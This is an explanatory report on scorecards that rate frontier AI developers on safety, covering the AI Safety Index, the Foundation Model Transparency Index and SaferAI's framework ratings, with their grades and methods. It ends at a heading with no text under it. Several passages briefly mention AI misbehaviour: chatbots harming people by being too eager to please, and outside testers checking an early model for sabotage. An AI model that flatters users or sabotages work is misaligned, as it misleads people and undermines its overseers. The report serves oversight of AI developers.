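# Scorecards and indices that rate frontier AI developers on safety

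## What the ratings are and how a rating is built

Several independent groups rate frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability of the day, on how safely they behave. A rating here means any published grade, score or rank for a developer's safety conduct. Three ratings are the best known. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which outside experts assign letter grades. Researchers at Stanford University and partner institutions publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts what companies disclose about their large general-purpose models. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores companies on how they manage risk.

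Most of the ratings cover the same developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. The raters have no official standing. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, describes his ratings as a stopgap while governments make no such assessments themselves (Chow, 2024, *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*).

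### The documents and tests behind a grade

Raters work largely from material that the companies produce, and three kinds of it come up constantly.

A safety framework is a company's published rules for finding, judging and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Most are conditional promises. The company names a dangerous capability, promises to test for it, and describes the protections it will put in place once a model has it. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, which METR, a research group that proposed the idea of such policies in 2023, quotes at length in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under that framework, a model counts as "High" for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices real help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered them. OpenAI promises to hold such a model back until it has "sufficiently minimized"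 the risk, so the strength of the promise depends largely on what counts as sufficient.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Many contain a pause commitment, a pledge to stop developing or releasing a model if the company cannot meet stated safety conditions. Nine of the twelve set conditions for halting release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Some companies have added a competitor-contingent clause, which makes a safeguard or a pause depend on what rival companies do. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's detailed study of the twelve, the California law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million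 for a company that violates its own.

While a framework covers a company's models in general, a system card, which some companies call a model card, is published with a single model to report its tests, limits and safeguards. A typical finding is OpenAI's report that deep research, its agent for long research tasks, was close to being able to help novices create known biological threats before safeguards. Raters also note when a card is missing. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without one, although the company had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

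Much of a system card covers dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause great harm. METR describes how Anthropic tested whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model that newer ones have long since surpassed, could help with biological weapons. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. It also had the model try to automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public benchmark of biology questions. The result of any such test depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out everything the model can do. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so the AI Safety Index scores companies on elicitation separately.

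### Six choices

An indicator is one item on which a rater scores a company, such as whether it has a whistleblower policy. To build a rating, someone has to decide which companies and indicators to include, what evidence to accept, who does the scoring, how much weight each indicator gets, and how to combine the scores. Any of these decisions can change a company's rank even if the company changes nothing.

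Ratings differ in how they choose companies. For the latest edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute chose nine companies by consulting a public leaderboard of model performance as it stood on 11 April 2026 and looking at which companies were still investing in frontier models. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the leaderboard's top ten that day, but the institute kept it for one more edition. SaferAI's study, by Stelling and colleagues, instead included every company that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. Its twelve companies include Cohere, Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA but not Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, so only five companies appear in both ratings. A company that publishes nothing can fail the AI Safety Index, but SaferAI's study leaves it out, so the study's average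 describes only companies that have published a framework.

What a high score means depends on the indicators. The AI Safety Index has 37 in six domains, which range from risk assessment to information sharing. Two of the indicators, on military use and the handling of major safety incidents, are new in 2026. SaferAI's study has 65, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100, all about disclosure. At its launch, about a third dealt with how a company builds a model, a third with the model itself and a third with its use. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the launch announcement from the university's institute for human-centered AI, explains that a company that discloses paying its data workers less than a living wage still earns the point for disclosing it.

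The ratings differ most in the evidence they use. The Future of Life Institute collected public documents, benchmark results and press reports up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a survey of 35 questions, which five of the nine answered. It could not check what companies claimed and had to assume that official reports were truthful. SaferAI's researchers read all public documents for their first ratings in 2024, then narrowed the evidence to frameworks alone. They reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, while a research paper may record something a company did once, and that large companies publish more of everything. This change affected the ranking. Meta scored one point higher than Google DeepMind on frameworks alone, while AI Lab Watch, a tracker that also credits other safety work, put Google DeepMind well ahead. The security firm Gray Swan tests the models instead of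 assessing companies' documents. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, its researchers run their own benchmarks on new releases and keep the questions private so that developers cannot train on them.

Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, grade companies for the AI Safety Index. Each grades the domains that suit their expertise, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed. SaferAI uses its own staff. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more reviewed it, and the group published its reasoning for all 780 pairings of a company with a criterion, so outsiders can dispute any of them. SaferAI also disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that then came third. The Stanford team also did its own scoring for the first transparency index, but it showed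 the companies its draft and changed some scores after hearing their objections.

The weight given to each indicator can decide the ranking. Suppose a rating scores two invented companies, Alder and Birch, from 0 to 100 on two indicators: how thoroughly they test models before release, and how good their whistleblower policy is.

| | Testing | Whistleblower policy | Total, weights 50/50 | Total, weights 70/30 |
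|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 30 | 55 | 65 |
| Birch | 50 | 70 | 60 | 56 |

With equal weights, Birch wins. A rater who gives testing 70 percent of the weight puts Alder first by nine points. The order flips when testing carries more than four sevenths of the weight, about 57 percent, and nobody has a theory of AI safety precise enough to show whether the right weight is above or below that. Existing ratings handle this differently. The transparency index gives every indicator one point, which amounts to equal weights. SaferAI's researchers set weights by their own view of what matters for managing risk. The Future of Life Institute fixes no weights within a domain and lets each expert decide. One early review, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, let readers change the scores and see the new totals, which at least shows how easily the ranking changes.

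The last step is to combine the scores. An average lets a strength make up for a weakness. A rater who thinks that a company is only as safe as its weakest point could use the lowest score instead, in which case Birch beats Alder by 50 to 30 whatever the weights. All three of the best-known ratings add or average. The AI Safety Index converts the experts' grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale (4.3 for an A+, 0 for an F), averages them for each domain, and computes the overall grade from the six domain averages. Because the domains count equally but contain different numbers of indicators, individual indicators can carry different weights. The safety frameworks domain has four indicators and the information sharing domain has ten, so if an expert treats the indicators within each domain alike, one on frameworks counts two and a half times as much as one on information sharing.

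SaferAI also mostly uses weighted averages, but where a company can reach the same goal by different routes, only the best route counts. Stelling and colleagues use the same scores to calculate a peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice of any rated company on every criterion. With equal weights, the ceiling for Alder and Birch is 75, well above either company's own score. It combines Alder's score for testing with Birch's score for its whistleblower policy. The peer ceiling is useful for responding to the complaint that a rater's standards are impossible, because some company has already committed in writing to each practice that goes into it.

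### The ratings since 2023

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index came out on 18 October 2023 and covered ten companies. Nine days later, just before an international summit on AI safety, the British government published 42 recommended practices for frontier developers, and Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues checked six companies against them. A second transparency index followed in May 2024. Stanford HAI announced the third and latest, which covers thirteen companies, on 9 December 2025 in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM, which runs the index, says in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that this was the first edition to change the indicators, and that it made several of them stricter. A fall in a company's score between 2024 and 2025 may therefore be partly due to the stricter indicators.

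SaferAI published its first ratings on 2 October 2024. Chow reported that they scored six companies on a scale from 0 to 5, and that the best score was 2.2. SaferAI later switched to percentages and began rating only frameworks, so those scores are a poor baseline for anything it has published since. Its most recent update was in July 2026.

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2024) in late 2024, covering six companies. The institute's list of past editions dates it to November, but the press coverage the institute collected for it starts in mid-December. New editions followed in July 2025 and on 2 December 2025. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced the December edition, which graded eight companies. The fourth edition, for summer 2026, came out in July 2026. No winter edition had followed by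 2 December 2026, when the institute's home page still listed the summer edition among its recent projects.

These ratings have all appeared within about three years, and in that time the raters have changed which companies they cover, which indicators they score or what evidence they use. A trend in the scores may therefore reflect those changes rather than a change in how safe the industry is.

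### Misuse, accidents and structure

Every rating described so far takes one company at a time. Whether that is enough depends on where the danger comes from.

AI risk is often divided into misuse and accidents. Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, as when a terrorist gets a model to help with a weapon. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in a way its makers did not intend. *Thinking About Risks From AI*, a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, argues that this division is incomplete. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, so they suggest stopping the person or fixing the system. The essay calls for also examining the incentives and surroundings that made that step likely. Structural risk, in this sense, arises from the interaction of many actors and their incentives, and it can exist without any single developer's mistake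 or user's malice.

Race dynamics are the pressure to cut safety work because rivals may get ahead. For example, three developers might each want to test their next model for three months, but expect the other two to release after one month and fear losing customers to them. All three then release after one month, with a third of the testing they wanted. This can happen before any user has acted maliciously or any model has malfunctioned, and each company can truthfully claim to test for as long as its rivals do.

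Some real company policies raise a similar worry. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines developers that judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, and that include competitors' models in that baseline. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure themselves against one another this way could all lower their standards.

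Another structural issue is concentration, where a few companies or states hold advanced AI or the chips and money behind it. Even if each earned an excellent grade, everyone else would still depend on them.

Given the evidence and choices behind a grade, what does it show about the company? And what do the grades, even taken together, leave out about the industry?

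## Grades from a panel of experts: the AI Safety Index

Of the three best-known ratings, the AI Safety Index relies most on judgement. SaferAI and the transparency index score companies item by item, so an outsider can dispute a single point. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts read a large file of evidence about nine companies and grade each one. They can consider things a checklist would miss, such as a string of lawsuits or a broken promise, but someone who doubts a grade can check it against little except the evidence.

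### From evidence to grade

The Future of Life Institute emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai responded, though Z.ai skipped the 16 of the 35 questions that covered whistleblower policies. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not respond. The institute's staff then sorted the material into six grading sheets, one per domain, which recorded what they knew about each company on each of the 37 indicators. The sheets also summarise the relevant law, including China's. Chinese companies tend to follow government standards instead of publishing voluntary commitments, and the institute did not want reviewers to judge them only by American practices.

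The reviewers received the sheets on 3 June, the cut-off date for evidence, along with a scale for each domain that describes each grade in one line. In existential safety, a B means a strong strategy that is likely to prevent catastrophe, and an F means no credible strategy. The standards are absolute, so in principle all nine companies could get an A. A single grade can also combine several criteria. A C in risk assessment means partial tests, "little external input" and serious harms that are mostly under control. A company that tests its models very well but lets no outsider check the results fits none of the grades. Since the institute sets no weights within a domain, each reviewer has to decide whether the testing or the outside checks matter more.

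After two rounds of averaging, first within each domain and then across the six, these are the results for summer 2026:

| | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
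| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The largest gap in the table, 0.69 points, separates Google DeepMind in third place from Meta in fourth.

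### What the panel graded

The risk assessment grade covers tests that companies have run on their current flagship models, rather than tests they have promised. Its six indicators are dangerous-capability evaluations, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who find flaws. The top three companies all got a C+, but the institute puts OpenAI slightly ahead because OpenAI tests for more kinds of risk and works with more outside testers. According to the reviewers, no company had run uplift trials on the models under review, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations.

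A grade for how a company tests its public model may reveal little about how it handles a stronger one. The evidence on Anthropic's testing mainly concerns Claude Opus 4.7. In its introduction, however, the institute cites another Anthropic model, Mythos, as too consequential to release without tight restrictions. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws.

The current harms domain has nine indicators. Four are collections of safety benchmarks, and three cover watermarks, user privacy and whether customers can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it. The last two are the new indicators on major incidents and military use. The benchmarks seem to have affected the grades less than one might expect. xAI's Grok 4.3 matched or beat Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro on all four collections, yet xAI got an F and Google DeepMind a C. The other indicators must account for the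 difference, and the reviewers' comments suggest that the one on incidents was responsible. According to researchers the institute cites, Grok produced about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks in early 2026, including about 23,000 depicting children.

Some of the benchmark figures also need care. Gemini scored 0.00 on a test of social bias, one of the five tests in Stanford's HELM Safety collection. The institute gives Gemini's average as 0.87, which is correct only without that test. With it, the average is 0.70. A score of exactly zero looks more like a failed test run than a real result, but the averages for other companies include the same test. Meta's newest model had no results in any of the four collections, so Meta's D- had to come from the remaining indicators.

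Military use is harder to grade. The indicator covers how much a company works with armed forces and what limits it sets, but the grading scale for the domain does not mention military work, so reviewers had no common way to compare a company that does a lot of military work under strict limits with one that does a little without limits. They discussed military use explicitly only for Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic had refused a Pentagon contract that allowed any lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The reviewers gave Anthropic credit for these limits but criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link between its model Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied that link.

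Other companies with fewer limits got less attention. Mistral earns 10 to 15 percent of its revenue from defence, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that decisions about how customers use its models are not the company's business. The institute's summary also describes xAI as committed to military AI "without ideological constraints", but the grading sheet shows that the phrase came from the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth.

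The institute takes its four indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, but its own panel assigns the grades. Five of the nine companies have published a framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not, and their D- reflects general commitments they have signed and the safety teams they employ. The reviewers mainly criticized the leading companies for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause.

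Every company does worst in existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The indicators are a company's published strategy for keeping such systems under control, its monitoring of models in internal use, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. No company got more than a D+. The reviewers found that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outsiders. The institute counted papers since 2023 on preventing extreme risks and found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, nine from Meta, four from Alibaba and none from the other four companies.

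Some reviewers also doubted that this research can work. One objected to relying on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because "detection is not prevention". Another argued that alignment, the effort to make a model do what people intend, is inadequate as a main strategy because some of the worst harms so far came from chatbots that were too eager to please. These are serious arguments, but they make the grade harder to interpret. A low grade can mean that a company has done little work, or that a reviewer thinks the whole approach is mistaken, in which case more papers wouldn't help.

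For the governance and accountability grade, the institute's own staff rated every company's whistleblower policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the policy protects people who report a breach of the safety framework. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7, and no other company scored above 1.0. The panel considered these scores along with each company's legal structure and record. Meta's record counted against it, because the company had obtained an arbitration ruling that bars a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about Meta, with a penalty of $50,000 per breach.

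The information sharing domain has ten indicators, more than any other. Anthropic leads it as the only company to publish both the standing instructions its chatbot receives and a detailed account of how its models should behave. One indicator tracks how companies lobby on proposed AI safety laws, through public statements, testimony and industry coalitions. The reviewers judged Anthropic's record generally positive and called Google DeepMind "largely uncooperative on policy". They criticised OpenAI for opposing California's SB 53, for backtracking on legislation in Illinois within a month, and for its connection to Leading the Future, a political fund. xAI said little on policy apart from Elon Musk's personal support for an earlier California bill.

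The same practice can count both for and against a company. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their best models, the numbers that make up a trained system, so anyone can download and change them. In the current harms domain, this counts against the companies because users can remove the safeguards, but also in their favor because customers can run the models privately. It also counts in their favor in the existential safety domain, because outside researchers can study the models in depth. Reviewers may have good reasons for weighing these effects differently, but a domain grade does not show how they weighed them.

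### Checking the arithmetic

Anthropic's domain grades are worth 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3 points on the grade-point scale. Their average is 2.55, but the published score is 2.66 because the institute averages the unrounded domain results and prints only letters for them. A domain average of 2.6 appears as a C+, the same as an average of 2.3. For all nine companies, the published score is higher than the average of the letter grades, as expected if the institute always rounds down.

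The next table compares the two figures. Its last column tests the effect of the weights by counting existential safety twice. Each total in that column is the sum of six times the published score and the existential safety grade, divided by seven.

| | Published score | Average of the six letters | Existential safety counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.47 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 2.14 (C) |
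| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.87 (C-) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.13 (D) |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.75 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.75 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 (F) |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.40 (F) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.28 (F) |

Doubling the weight lowers every score. Google DeepMind drops to a C- and Meta to a D, but the order hardly changes. The last column uses the printed letters for existential safety, so the true averages could be somewhat higher. Even so, only Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which start 0.01 apart, could change places.

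The ranking is stable because the companies that do well in one domain mostly do well in the others. The main exception is the current harms domain, where Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both beat Meta. That domain carries 17 percent of the total weight, and it would need between 38 and 49 percent, depending on the decimals hidden by rounding, for Z.ai to overtake Meta overall. Only an extreme choice of weights would change the top four here, although the choice of weights can easily reverse a ranking in principle.

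The letter grades are much less robust. If the institute rounded to the nearest grade instead of rounding down, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+. xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-, and only Mistral would fail. Two of the institute's headline findings therefore depend on rounding down: that no company scored above a C+, and that one company each from the United States, China and Europe failed.

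Individual reviewers also matter at these margins. If all seven graded a domain and one of them raised a company's grade there from a C to a B, the company's overall score would rise by a seventh of a sixth of a point, or 0.024. OpenAI was 0.02 short of a C+. With fewer reviewers on the domain, the same change would raise the score by more.

The institute's report also contradicts itself in places. The results table gives OpenAI a C, while the text on the same page gives it a C+. The C is consistent with the rounding used for the other companies, and *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) also reports a C. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so the text may be left over from that edition. The institute also writes that "No company exceeds C-" in existential safety, which is true but misleading, since the best grade is a D+. The grading sheet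 on incidents lists survey answers about emergency drills under Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey. None of these errors changes a score, though the last one may have misled the reviewers, who had the same sheet.

### Four editions without a clean trend

The institute has described the index as a way to follow companies over time. The number of companies has grown with every edition, from six in 2024 to seven and then eight in 2025 and nine in 2026. *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) announced the July 2025 edition, and Google DeepMind has remained behind OpenAI since. By then the index included DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, now Z.ai. In December 2025, Cumming announced that the top performers were widening their lead. Anthropic and OpenAI had a C+ and Google DeepMind had a C, while Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had a D and Alibaba Cloud had a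 D-. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reported that Meta, DeepSeek and xAI had "some of the worst grades possible".

Between December and July, four companies fell by at least one letter step and one rose. Some of these changes may be very small. If the institute rounded down in December as well, a C+ covered scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's fall to 2.28 could be as small as 0.02 points. Meta's rise from a D to a D+ could be just as small. Meta also climbed from sixth place to fourth, but the companies in fourth to seventh place all had a D in December, so less than 0.3 points separated them. The falls for xAI (at least 0.35 points) and DeepSeek (at least 0.53) are harder to dismiss.

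Even a large fall, like xAI's, can have several causes. xAI answered the survey in December but not in 2026. The 2026 edition, which came just after Grok's image scandal, was also the first to include an indicator on major incidents. xAI's conduct may well have become worse too. A drop of two full letters in one domain lowers the overall score by 0.33, so the new indicator alone could explain much of the change.

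Readers cannot remove the two new indicators and recalculate the grades, because the reviewers grade whole domains rather than individual indicators. They can, however, leave out current harms, the domain that contains both, and compare the other five. The panel has also changed, though only slightly since December. Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, has joined since then. The institute kept 35 indicators from the December edition, which makes December to July the most reasonable comparison. A trend across all four editions would partly reflect changes in which companies the institute graded and what it graded them on.

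### Hidden disagreement, trust and silence

Keeping individual grades confidential may help reviewers be frank about companies that fund research in their field. But readers then can't tell from the average whether the reviewers agreed. A company averages a C if every reviewer gives it a C, but also if half give it an A and half an F.

The published scores reveal a little about how the reviewers disagreed. Mistral's score of 0.33 means that its six domain results add up to about 1.98. Its D- in information sharing accounts for less than 1.0 of this, so the five domains where it got an F must contribute nearly a full point between them. The lowest passing grade is worth 0.7, so a domain can average between zero and 0.7 only if some reviewers failed the company and others passed it. This must have happened in at least two of the five domains. The institute mentions one such split, in which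 some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted in their favour that nobody had reported any retaliation against whistleblowers. The scores reveal much less about the top companies, where a few hundredths of a point decide a letter grade.

Another weakness is that the institute has to rely on what companies say about themselves. Anthropic and Meta told it that they had put most of their safety frameworks into practice, while the same table lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as still in progress. Readers cannot tell from the index whether Meta is further along than OpenAI or just rated itself more generously. For Chinese companies, the index sometimes treats a legal requirement as evidence of what they do. Its sheet on watermarks marks DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud as labelling AI-generated text on the grounds that a national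 standard requires it.

Candour can even put a company at a disadvantage. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing relates to its internal use of a model, and it admitted that some of this testing finished only after broad internal use. The institute now recommends that OpenAI examine the risks of internal use earlier. The advice is sensible, but the other companies avoided it by not disclosing this information.

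More often, not disclosing information lowers a company's grade. Where the institute had no information about part of a whistleblower policy, it gave zero points. Mistral states that it has a formal policy and an anonymous reporting channel, but it has not published the policy, and it averaged 0.5 out of 10. Google has not published a full policy either, but it described its policy in the survey and got 5.6, slightly more than OpenAI, whose policy is public. Mistral would have received the same score whether its policy was better or worse than Google's.

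Marking companies down for what they don't disclose is defensible. Outsiders have no reason to trust a safeguard they cannot see, and a rater that gave silent companies the benefit of the doubt would reward secrecy. But an F then means that a company has not shown its work, which is a weaker claim than that it has done none. The institute accepts that it often cannot tell "poor transparency" from poor practice. It also leaves out some important subjects because hardly any company discloses them, such as how much they spend on protecting their model weights from theft. Silence therefore lowers a company's grade only on subjects that enough of its rivals disclose.

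### A rater that also campaigns

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation as well as grading companies, and some of its indicators reflect this. Companies score better on the lobbying indicator if they support the kind of law the institute wants. Another indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. A third records whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably object that declining to endorse the ban or answer the survey is not a safety failure.

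Answering the survey probably has little direct effect on the scores. If reviewers weigh the ten indicators in information sharing equally, each is worth a sixtieth of the total, and going from an F to an A on one of them adds 0.067 points. That would not affect the leading companies much, but xAI is only 0.05 points short of a D-, so full marks for answering the survey could have lifted it out of an F.

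Signing the statement on superintelligence does not seem to have helped companies' grades much. The institute found a chief executive's signature from only one of the nine companies, Z.ai, which got a D for information sharing. Anthropic came first in that domain although nobody in its leadership had signed. The institute does not seem to favour its past supporters either. Elon Musk supported it early on, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and his company xAI received a failing grade.

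The panel may also share the institute's outlook. The institute selected the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Several take public positions on the questions they grade. Sneha Revanur leads Encode, a youth organisation that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger initiated a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. On the Future of Life Institute's website, Krueger calls the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". People who have studied a danger for years often have strong views about it, so these positions don't make the grades wrong. But a panel with different views on how likely catastrophe is, or on whether a company should pause while its rivals continue, might grade the same evidence differently.

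The institute concedes that reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes the grades less consistent. It regards its benchmark results as a minimum, because they miss harms such as psychological dependence on chatbots and damage to education. It plans to cover more of these harms in later editions. It answers doubts about its evidence mainly by publishing the grading sheets and the survey responses. This is a strength, because readers can disagree with the panel about the facts even without knowing how each member graded.

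The companies have said little in public about their grades. When the December 2025 edition came out, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told reporters that the company would keep improving safety and governance "at pace with capabilities", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. xAI sent what appeared to be an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". The other six companies did not immediately respond.

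## Scores for what companies disclose: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The AI Safety Index's reviewers consider a company's failure to disclose information along with test results, lawsuits and broken promises. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores only disclosure, so it is unclear how much its scores reflect safety.

### One hundred yes-or-no questions

The latest edition, from December 2025, sorts its 100 indicators into three domains. The upstream domain has 34 indicators on the resources that go into a model, such as training data, paid labour, chips and electricity. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its capabilities, its risks and how the company released it. The downstream domain has 36 indicators on how people use the model, what effects it has and how the company handles problems. The index gives no partial credit, so Anthropic scored zero on "basic model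 properties" because it disclosed what kinds of input and output Claude 4 handles but not the model's size or architecture. Anthropic complained that the index's researchers should have split that indicator into parts.

For *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies in spring 2025 and asked each to write a report on its flagship model that addressed every indicator. Seven did: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The researchers compiled the reports themselves for six companies they thought too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The others got no score, including Microsoft, Apple and NVIDIA, which had declined to take part. One company explained that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for firms that sell mainly to other businesses, but the three top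 scorers were firms of that kind.

To compile the six reports, the researchers searched company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings. They also ran an AI agent, built on Claude, that searched the same sources. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and it missed information that they had found on eight. Even experts who spend weeks on such a search evidently overlook a good deal of what a company has published. The researchers merged the two sets of findings and did all the scoring themselves.

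Two researchers separately scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4 percent of them. Two people awarding points at random, at about the same rate, would agree only a little over half the time. Every company then received its draft scores and had a week to respond, whether or not it had written its own report. On average, companies clarified or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators and their scores rose by 9.71 points, with AI21 Labs gaining 19.

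Indicator 50, which covers testing by outsiders before a model's release, illustrates how the index awards points. To get the point, a company must name the testers and disclose any payment and the terms of their work, such as whether the company controls what they may publish. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* lists several outside testers that Anthropic had named for Claude 4. They included Apollo Research, a safety organisation that Anthropic had hired to look for sabotage by an early version of the model, and the American and British government AI institutes. Anthropic scored zero on the indicator because it had not disclosed the terms of the testers' work.

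Under the same rule, a company also gets the point if it states that no outsider tested its model. Anthropic would have scored higher if it had allowed no outside testing and said so. The rule makes sense for an index of transparency, because the public learns something important from such an admission. Companies can also earn points by disclosing that they have no whistleblower policy, no risk thresholds or no protections against theft of their model weights. Anthropic got a point on legal protection for outside researchers partly because it had made clear that its promise not to sue them doesn't cover testing of its models.

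### The results

The average score is 40.69. The third column of the table below is the total score on the five indicators about risks and the five about mitigations, which are the steps a company takes to reduce those risks.

| | Score | Risks and mitigations (of 10) | Who compiled the report | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 | Company | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 | Company | +16 |
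| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 | Company | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 | Researchers | -5 |
| Google | 41 | 3 | Company | -6 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 | Company | -2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 7 | Company | -14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 | Researchers | New |
| Meta | 31 | 1 | Company | -29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 | Researchers | New |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 | Researchers | -37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 | Researchers | New |
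| xAI | 14 | 0 | Researchers | New |

Wan and colleagues give Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta a score of 28 in one passage, but these differ from the scores in the table. Only the table's scores are consistent with the published average, and the points in Anthropic's report add up to 46.

IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. It earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. The Stanford centres that run the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose these partnerships and say they did not affect the results. Stanford publishes the evidence and a reason for each point, so readers can check the scoring themselves.

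Five of the companies, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. All five ranked in the middle, between fourth and ninth. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a very good one. A simpler explanation may be that these companies can afford staff to write usage policies and privacy notices, which earn downstream points, and that they have the most to lose by revealing how they build their models. Anthropic fits this explanation well, with 26 of the 36 downstream points but only 3 of the 34 upstream ones. For 27 of the 100 indicators, it answered that the information was proprietary.

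Companies disclose least about their training data. They earned only 15 percent of the available points for disclosing its basic properties, such as its size and languages. They did little better on how much people use their models and for what (25 percent), on computing power (26 percent) and on the models' wider impact (29 percent). Ten of the thirteen disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water that went into training. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it ran, so outsiders cannot tell whether a model solved a test or was trained on the answers.

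Twelve companies published tests of what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a product, while risk results can be used to sue the company. Eight companies described how they protect their model weights from theft. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on whether their mitigations work.

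### How much of the index concerns catastrophe

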